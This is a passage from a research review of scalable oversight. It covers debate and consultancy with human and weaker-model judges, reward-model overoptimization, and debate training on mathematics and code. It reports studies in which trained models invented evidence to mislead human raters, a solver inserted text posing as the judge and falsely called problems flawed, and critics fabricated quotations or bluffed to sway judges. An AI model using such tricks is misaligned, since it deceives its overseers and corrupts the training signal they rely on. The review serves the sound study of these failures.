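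It is harder to explain why confidence tracked accuracy in some experiments but not in others. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues, verdicts that people gave with high confidence were more accurate than the rest. But the detective-story judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half of the time. One difficult story, about a missing briefcase, may be responsible. Only 29% of the people who gave reasons for their verdict on it had accused the right person, and a debate that leads most of its readers to the same wrong answer can also make them confident. If that is the reason, developers could not use confidence to filter out wrong verdicts on the questions where they most need to.

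It is also unclear how judges' prior beliefs affect debate. Debate did better than consultancy both with judges who had no opinion about a story and with judges who had opinions about climate change. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people who were less confident at the start gained about 4 points more from the debate than the others, a difference that could easily be chance. These studies differ in their debaters, topics and measures, so comparing them can't show how strong a belief has to be before a debate stops changing minds.

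Format may also matter. The science debates gave each side three short turns, and the detective debates followed a fixed sequence of openings, arguments and rebuttals. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026), including Recchia, study looser debates in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. The science judges read finished transcripts, so they couldn't ask questions that might have settled the matter, such as whether anyone had ever bought a ticket on Concorde.

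## Experiments in which weaker models stand in for human raters

Experiments with human judges are slow and expensive. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people to find 68 suitable judges for their COVID-19 study, and each judgement took about 11 minutes. Many researchers therefore replace the human judge with a language model weaker than the models it judges. This lets them collect far more verdicts and test how the verdict on a transcript changes with a different judge or different instructions. They usually take questions from benchmarks with an answer key, so they can mark every verdict and measure how well the judge does alone.

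The substitution assumes that a weak model judging a strong one makes roughly the same kinds of mistakes as a person judging a system beyond human ability. A method that helps the weak model should therefore also help the person, and for the same reason, though their scores needn't match.

### Nine tasks and four judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) compared debate, consultancy and direct answering on nine benchmarks, using about 5 million calls to language models. The researchers reduced every question to two answer options. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which are now old.

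Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant had to defend an assigned answer, though Kenton and colleagues call this form of consultancy a weak baseline. Results were more mixed when they compared debate with a judge who answers alone.

| Questions | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Three benchmarks with an article hidden from the judge | Better for every judge except Gemma 7B |
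| Five text benchmarks with nothing hidden | Better for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| One benchmark with images, nothing hidden | No clear difference (Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge) |

When a question came with an article, every judge did best by reading the article itself. On the other text questions, Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging debates between copies of itself. Only GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were in a position similar to a human rater's, and they gained little or nothing. The judges may also have had a disadvantage that people don't, because developers train models heavily on answering questions and judging a debate may be unfamiliar to them.

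When the arguing model chose its own side, judges in open consultancy were about as likely to accept a wrong choice as a right one. In open debate, where an opponent argued for the other answer, they accepted slightly fewer right choices and rejected many more wrong ones. On the questions with nothing hidden, overall accuracy was about the same. To see how this can happen, suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 questions. One judge accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong, which is 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Another accepts 85% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, which is 68 and 14. Both judges are correct 74 times, but in training, the first would reward four more wrong answers.

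### A stronger critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used newer models and a measure that separates these two judges. A proposer wrote an answer, and a critic (the same model in a different role) said whether it agreed and why. After two more rounds of argument, a weaker judge, which saw the whole problem and the answer, decided whether the answer was correct. The baseline was open consultancy. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one.

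Their measure is macro-F1. For each label the judge can give, "correct" or "incorrect", one calculates

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of answers that deserve the label and get it, $FP$ the number that get it wrongly, and $FN$ the number that deserve it and don't get it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If a proposer is right 75% of the time, a judge who passes everything is 75% accurate. But its $F_1$ is 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

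The table gives the gain in macro-F1 from debate over consultancy, in points (hundredths). It also gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself, which Elasky and colleagues estimated by reviewing transcripts.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge did its own check: consultancy | Judge did its own check: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
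| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain in the top row fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate. Debate therefore raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three pairings, and any gain in the other two was too small for the experiment to detect.

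### When the critic has something to add

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. Models must be better at checking answers than at producing them, and the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer. Every model in the study met the first condition, including those in the pairings where debate had no effect. The critic met the second in the three pairings where debate helped, but it was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and less than a point better in the smaller Qwen pairing.

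The judge must also check the critic's statements. If a critic says that a program fails on an empty list, the judge should work out what the program does with an empty list, rather than just note that the critic disagrees with the proposer and pick a side. The gpt-oss judge checked the work in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but in only 31% after a debate, as if the critic's presence had made checking unnecessary.

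Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so we can't tell from the data whether either would be enough alone. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because they have only five pairings. The three judges that benefited were also generally stronger models.

Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening statement. In the pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the answer and one critique agreed 94 to 99% of the time with judges who saw the full debate. A developer could therefore skip the rebuttals when labelling answers. Rebuttals might still matter in training, which the study didn't test.

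Most of the benefit was in rejecting wrong answers. The $F_1$ score for incorrect answers rose by 21 to 25 points in the three successful pairings, while the score for correct answers rose by only 4 to 7. One critique lowered the larger Qwen judge's approval of wrong answers by 35 points and left its approval of right answers almost unchanged. Opus 4.5 was an exception because it rejected too many right answers without a critique. The critique raised its approval of right answers by 33 points, but also raised its approval of wrong answers somewhat.

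### How solid the gain is

Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen pairing's transcripts to a stronger judge and also tried simpler instructions.

| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (could be chance) |

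The debate scores changed little, but the consultancy scores rose. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test case, which seems to have led the smaller judge to overrule correct answers. Half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from the instructions weakening the baseline. The remaining gain shrinks as the judge catches up with the critic, which fits the explanation that this gain comes from the critic's better judgement.

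*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added mathematics problems, for a total of eight combinations of models and task. Debate beat consultancy in five of them. But on mathematics, the judge often did worse after hearing a consultant defend an answer than after seeing the answer alone. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 with the bare answer, 0.682 after the consultant defended it and 0.746 after a debate, so debate only undid the damage from one-sided advocacy. For the larger Qwen pairing, the scores were 0.641, 0.535 and 0.690, so debate gained 15.5 points over consultancy but only about 5 over the bare answer.

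A reader objected that macro-F1 favours judges who divide their verdicts more evenly between the two labels, whether or not they know anything. Elasky and colleagues calculated how random judges with the same pass rates would score on the code problems, and found that this effect accounted for about 1 point of the 14-point gain. Ordinary accuracy also rose significantly in all five successful cases, by 2.5 to 10.9 points. The same reader thought that a critic who may agree with the proposer is a grading aid rather than an opponent. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates aren't adversarial, so the results provide little evidence about a critic who is trying to win.

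They also suspect that their judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic. The larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of answers it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from the questions, since those that fool the critic are probably harder. But this judge had checked the work in nearly all of its correct verdicts, so a judge can apparently go through the steps of checking and still adopt the critic's conclusion. Every judge also came from the same company as its critic, and two related models are more likely to miss the same errors.

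Even the answer keys, which are a main reason for using models, can be wrong. Elasky and colleagues had first tried BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, where debate had seemed to make judges far more willing to pass bad code. Their AI-assisted review flagged at least one problem in 646 of the tasks. In one, the instructions asked for a range of dates including both the first and last day, which makes ten days for 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote code that followed the instructions, and the judge was marked wrong for passing it.

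### Letting the models settle their disagreement

If a judge mostly follows the critic, the stronger models might as well work out the answer between themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this with two consultants who start with different answers to a question. In each round, each consultant reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step on which they differ. It then updates its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other one. The consultants stop when they agree or after five rounds. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and answers the question.

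The test used 620 multiple-choice questions, at graduate level or harder, on which exactly one of the two consultants was right at the start. The consultant pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate, with each consultant holding to its first answer | 49.2% |
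| Two consultants who never see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The more accurate consultant alone | 64.6% |

Since one of the two answers was always right, guessing at random between them would score 50%. Debate did not help these judges choose. Disagreement resolution did much better, but the judge had almost no part in it. The consultants reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini adopted their shared answer in 605 of the 607 cases Jiang and colleagues analysed. The 62.1% is therefore essentially the consultants' own accuracy after talking to each other, and always trusting the more accurate consultant would have scored higher.

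The consultants could also persuade each other to abandon correct answers. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, Claude Sonnet 4 alone was right 63.6% of the time, but after it discussed the questions with GPT-4o, the judges scored about 38%. Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong conclusion an "agreement trap" and warn that it could lead people to over-rely on the result. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the consultants are honest. If a dishonest consultant persuaded the other, the judge would see two experts in agreement and no objection to follow up. In a debate, the judge still sees the objection, and judges in their stronger groups did about 3 points better with debate than with disagreement resolution.

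### Scoring a method by what it rewards

Deferring to a good model gives accurate verdicts without any oversight, so accuracy can't be the whole test. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed measuring how much better an AI system does by telling the truth than by lying. They run each method twice, once with a system arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. If $p_{\text{true}}$ and $p_{\text{false}}$ are the probabilities the judge gives to the system's answer in the two runs, the agent score difference is

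$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

A judge who gives 0.8 to the truthful system and 0.6 to the liar produces an ASD of 0.29. A judge who believes whatever the system chooses to say would produce an ASD of zero, because a lie would work just as well as the truth. Yet in a small trial on school mathematics, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time, that judge would be over 90% accurate.

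For their own experiment, they replaced the logarithms with a squared-error score, which makes the ASD twice the gap between the two probabilities. The table shows their results converted back into this gap. GPT-4o-mini judged 100 school mathematics problems, and some of the arguing models had a calculator, but the judge did not.

| Method | Average lead of the truthful system over the liar |
|---|---|
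| Debate (four versions) | 68 to 71 points |
| Judge decides alone | 62 points |
| Judge reads one argument for one side | 61 points |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge (four versions) | 14 to 18 points |

Consultancy did far worse than a single argument with no questions, apparently because talking to the judge gave a liar more chances to persuade it. Debate's advantage over the unaided judge was small, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as a demonstration. The liars were ordinary models told to defend a wrong answer, and a system with its own reasons to deceive might do it better. An average can also hide a rare lie that does serious damage, so Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future tests look at the worst cases too.

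### When checking a few facts made judges worse

In an experiment described in a 2026 forum post, giving the judge a way to check facts made it do worse, though it ought to have helped. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one honest and one dishonest, debated 106 questions about invented countries. The debaters had a page-long description of the country that the judge couldn't see. The judge could submit a few of their statements to another model, which had the description and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure except the last is based on 318 verdicts.

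| Facts the judge could check | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 verdicts) | not tested |

The larger judge's new mistakes mostly came from checking a nearly true statement by the honest debater. For example, it asked whether one country had paid a fine "without dispute". The description confirmed the payment and didn't mention a dispute, but the fact-checking model answered "no", which made the honest debater seem to be lying. The smaller judge tended to confirm a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trust the rest of that debater's case. A better fact-checking model might prevent the larger judge's errors but would not prevent the smaller judge's, which a person could easily make too. Some of Recchia and colleagues' participants did so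 when they confirmed details of GPT-4's reasoning and became surer of its wrong conclusion.

### Where models and people part ways

People and models sometimes respond to a method in the same way. In Rahman and colleagues' study, human judges sided with the consultant in about 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong, a gap of 21 points. After a debate, they chose the true side 70% of the time and the false side 30%, a gap of 40 points. Before any help, the gap was between 23 and 26 points. GPT-4o-mini's results on school mathematics fell in the same order, with debate best, no help in the middle and consultancy worst. The tasks have little in common, which makes the match more interesting but also easier to attribute to chance.

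AI judges can match people's average accuracy without judging the way people do, though. After a debate, Rahman and colleagues' AI judges without personas were right 69.8% of the time, and people were right 70.1% of the time. Personas based on particular human judges should have brought the models closer to those people, but they raised the models' accuracy to 78.5%. If the models had already been right about the same claims as people, and for the same reasons, adding personas would probably have changed little.

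The models in Carro and colleagues' experiment differed more sharply from people, who gained more from the debates because they started out knowing less about the subjects. A gap in general ability between two models doesn't reproduce the particular gap between a person and an AI system, and the same debates can give opposite results depending on what the judge already knows.

Agreement with human scores is also a limited guide to whether a model can stand in for human raters. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared models with people as raters of debate speeches. It found that some models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and that larger models generally agreed better. Yet strong models tended to give lower scores than people. A developer could use such a model to rank speeches, but its scores would be misleading about which speeches a human audience would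 find good enough.

Model judges are most useful for finding out why a method works or fails, because researchers can change one thing at a time and rerun the test. Elasky and colleagues identified their two conditions through this kind of work. An employer could test both on people before paying for a critic, by comparing the critic's verdicts with the raters' unaided ones and then watching whether raters still check the work after reading the critique. People may behave like the model judges here, since contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, much as the judges who benefited from debate ended up within 3 points of their critic.

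Researchers still need human verdicts to estimate how much a method would help people, but perhaps not on every transcript. They could have a model judge all the debates and people judge a random sample, then use PPI++ to correct the estimate based on the model's verdicts. Because the aim would be to estimate the share of debates that people judge correctly, this would reduce the number of human verdicts needed only if the model tended to be right and wrong on the same debates as people.

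## Experiments in which the judgements are used as a training signal

Most of the judges described so far assessed answers from models that were not trained on the judges' verdicts. But developers want verdicts largely for training, where each verdict changes the model's later answers. A judge that does well on a fixed set of answers can therefore fail badly when a model is trained on its verdicts.

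Suppose a model answers 100 mathematics problems and gets 60 right. The judge accepts all 60 and rejects 36 of the 40 wrong answers, but accepts the other four, which cite a theorem that doesn't exist. The judge is right 96% of the time. Training then rewards the model for every accepted answer. The model can get more reward by solving harder problems or by citing the invented theorem more often, and the second is easier to learn. If 30 of the 40 wrong answers end up citing it, the judge accepts 90 answers instead of 64, although the model still gets only 60 right. The judge's accuracy falls to 70% even though the judge hasn't changed.

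### Optimizing too hard against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimized a language model against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell.

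One way they optimized was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks its favourite. They measured how far this moves the answers from the original model's with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. That is about 6 for the best of 1,000 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score follows

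$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the last $d$. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely did better than chance. A penalty for moving too far from the original model had the same effect as stopping early.

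Gao and colleagues conclude that random noise alone can't explain the fall in the true score. If a reward model's score is the true score plus noise, and the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then picking answers by the model's score still raises the true score, by half the apparent gain. Systematic errors like the invented theorem are an obvious candidate for another cause.

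Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far one can safely optimize with a given amount of preference data. They treat the quality of possible answers as random draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the average gain in true quality is at most

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

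$p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limits the gain because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and provide no information about the rest. If $p$ is 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations and a million allow 5.4, so a thousand times more data raises the maximum gain by only 38%. The KL limit should also grow slowly, roughly as $\log(pM)$, since a tighter limit wastes data and a looser one risks over-optimization.

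Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in their results. Their proof allows for random noise in the labels, but not for raters who share a false rule.

### People who approved more wrong answers

Gao and colleagues' experiment involved no people, so it leaves open whether over-optimization fools people as well as reward models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that studied critiques of critiques, tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. The 35 people who judged the reading answers had the passage and three minutes for each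 answer. The ten students who judged the programs knew Python, had ten minutes for each program, and could write tests and run the code.

For the reading questions, one reward model was trained on human evaluations of similar answers and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. There were too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model for them. A pilot study had shown that people tested a program with about 2.4 simple cases on average, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, slightly below the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

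| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong human verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human evaluations | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

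The models became hardly any more accurate. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong answers became more convincing. In the first row, people's judgements ended up worse than chance.

The trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, so people relied on a few tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the original model's program failed the tests that people wrote.

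Wen and colleagues checked whether people had simply made less effort, but the students spent slightly longer on programs after training, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. When they trained the models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem lay mostly in the reward. The models were small and the raters were hurried, and someone with an hour for each program might have caught more errors. But users who vote on chatbot answers often spend less time than these raters did.

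### Paying a critic for the solver's losses

A debate might counter this because each debater faces an opponent who also improves during training. The first experiments trained debaters on questions about a text hidden from the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael fine-tuned a Llama model on debates against itself, with half of the debaters assigned the wrong answer. They measured skill by how often a debater beat earlier and later versions of itself. Michael reported that debate was the only method they tried where stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy. But since each debater had to defend an assigned answer, the experiment couldn't show whether a model gives better answers after this training.

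Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) investigated that question at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward instead of a reward model trained on human choices. The researchers used mathematics problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Every problem had a known answer, but in the main conditions they used the answers only to measure the results, not for training.

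The solver was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems. The solver began slightly below that level and soon passed it. In the baseline, the solver wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes were in its favour, the solver earned a reward of 0.75.

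In the debate condition, a critic read the solution and wrote a reply before the judge voted. The critic gained whatever the solver lost, so if the solver earned 0.75, the critic earned 0.25. The same model played both roles, with different instructions, and learned from both. In each role the model could reason at length in private, and the judge saw only the final text. A third condition rewarded the solver for matching the known answer, to estimate the best achievable result.

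To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines two differences. One is Youden's index $J$, the judge's pass rate on right answers minus its pass rate on wrong ones. The other, $D$, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of rejected answers that are right. For a judge that does better than chance,

$$\text{MCC} = \sqrt{J \cdot D}$$

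A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often scores 0. In the example with the invented theorem, $J$ starts at 0.9 and $D$ at 0.94, so the MCC is 0.92. Training lowers $J$ to 0.25, $D$ to 0.67 and the MCC to 0.41. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training.

With the solver alone, the reward rose steadily while the judge's MCC fell, and the solver's accuracy rose and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that posed as the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of its answers 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them at 60%. It also claimed that problems were flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

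With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy on unseen problems was also higher, at 74.7% against 72.6% for the solver alone. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the solver alone and training on known answers.

The 2-point gain in peak accuracy is less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They pooled three runs of the baseline and four of debate with varying settings, and trained on the known answers only once.

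The stability after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and training the solver alone would probably continue well past its best point. However, the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so part of the stability may come from slower training. A baseline trained equally slowly would be a cleaner comparison.

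Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy began much lower but rose to about the same peak, both with and without a critic, because right answers still received more reward. They call this a mild test, since an instruction is easier to unlearn than behaviour learned in earlier training.

### Why the critics had to be brief

Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's visible text to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised it for going over. Without a limit, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, add that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The solver had little to learn from because it usually lost whether or not it was right.

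The 150-word limit may leave too little room to explain a subtle error, and it didn't make the critic honest. One version of the prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but late in training the critic rarely did, since it was rewarded only when the solver lost. Some critiques pointed out steps that the solver had skipped. Others quibbled over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, or used bold type and capital letters to claim that a solution had a catastrophic flaw.

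Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest critic in principle, because developers keep only the solver's first answer after training and the critic matters only for the training signal it gives. In their view, the critic should attack the solution as hard as it can, and a right answer has to survive the attack. They concede that the critic attacked less forcefully than they had hoped. Kenton and colleagues think critics will hack the judge by default unless something restricts them.

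### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge to see how debate works when the judge depends on it more. They turned off its private reasoning and kept its written response under 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver hacked this judge very quickly. A critic helped, and a third turn in which the solver replied to the critic helped more, bringing the solver close to the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and a single critique. The third turn did not help the normal judge, whose performance already held up without it.

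The transcripts were less encouraging. With the weak judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The solver replied with accusations too, and used capital letters. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal, and the solver's first answers improved.

Other ways of helping the judge failed. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking. Making the solver write in short numbered steps gave a lower peak and a steeper decline. Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic to convince the judge of the true verdict, using the known answers. It learned slowly, although a critic trained only to label solutions as right or wrong learned reasonably well, so persuading a weak judge seems to require a different skill from recognising errors.

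Another result may explain why hacking is so easy. When the solver trained on a judge's verdicts, its reward was almost as high on unseen problems as on the training problems, but the gap was much larger when it trained on the known answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skill is more specific. A trick learned on a few problems can therefore work on all of them.

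### Accuracy rose while the critic fooled the judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, ran a similar experiment with smaller models and got a less clear result. Two copies of Qwen3-30B played solver and critic on the harder problems of MATH, a set of competition questions, and Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. Accuracy rose under every kind of training. Debate training raised it more than training a solver alone, but less than training on the known answers. With a stronger judge, which could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, the methods were hard to tell apart.

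But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, whether the solution was right or wrong. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The weak judge rejected more and more correct answers, and after about 50 training steps its verdicts became much less accurate.

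The solver could keep improving because only the differences in reward between attempts at the same problem counted in training. Wells and colleagues had the models play eight debates per problem and subtracted the average reward from each debate's reward. Suppose a hostile critic leads a judge to accept 30% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the solver is right on 80% of problems, this judge is correct only 43% of the time. A second judge, who accepts 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, is correct 78% of the time. But the first judge accepts right answers 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, while the second accepts them only 5 points more often. The first judge therefore gives a better training signal, provided that its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers don't converge as the critic improves.

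Wells and colleagues call their results an illustration. The results come from a single random seed, and the researchers spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the solver alone.

### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) tested the critic's role without training any model. For each of 28 programming, puzzle and formal-proof questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every solution-critique pair. The researchers simulated training the critic by favouring the critiques that lowered a solution's score most, and simulated training the solver by favouring the solutions that scored best after those critiques. This let them increase the optimization pressure on each role separately.

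Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on the programming questions while raising the judge's approval. Adding a critic reversed the decline. A rebuttal from the solver raised accuracy further on the programs and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Selecting for stronger critiques made no measurable difference, and a critic that only followed its instructions helped about as much as one optimized to win.

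Kenton and colleagues report the opposite from preliminary runs, in which frozen critics did no better than no critic. They conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the solver.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B, one-word verdicts |
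| Pressure on the models | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection among 50 solutions |
| Limit on a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, several hundred words | One to three paragraphs |
| Solver's accuracy with a critic | Higher peak, stayed near it | Rose above the solver alone | Usually higher |
| Judge's verdicts | Held up for much longer | Got much worse | Not the main measure |

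The results of the two studies that trained models differ less for the solver than for the judge. The length of the critiques may explain much of this, since Kenton and colleagues also saw the critic overwhelm the judge when they set no length limit. Wells and colleagues blame the critic's having the last word and no reward for honesty, but both were also true in Kenton and colleagues' two-turn debates. The solvers' room for improvement also differed. Kenton and colleagues argue that Wells and colleagues had to weaken their solver by restricting its reasoning because it could already solve most of its problems. A critic that sees mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, so it gains more by bluffing.

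The studies may disagree about training the critic because they differ in how strongly they optimised the solver. By Gao and colleagues' formula, picking the best of ten solutions moves a model by a KL divergence of only 1.4. Reinforcement learning moves it much further and can also discover a trick that works on every question, which selection among 50 solutions to a single question can't do. A solver can learn to get past a critic that never changes, just as it can with a fixed judge. The Arcadia researchers say that training the critic might help only once the solver has begun to exploit the untrained one. Their samples were also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

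How well debate trains models may also depend on the protocol. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent assigns probabilities instead of finding the flaw. They matched the rewards to the theory, but found that what the models learned through reinforcement learning did not match the game's incentives.

### Retraining the judge

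The judge was frozen in all these training runs. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. One response is to update the judge as the solver changes. In the opening example, someone could label 100 of the trained model's answers, including the 30 wrong ones that cite the invented theorem. A judge trained on these labels would learn to reject such answers, and the model would have to find another weakness. Wells and colleagues mention training the judge further in this way as an option.

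Anthropic (2023) described a debate project in which the judge trained extensively against a fixed set of debaters on questions with known answers. The aim was for the judge and debaters to learn together which habits of argument lead to accurate verdicts.

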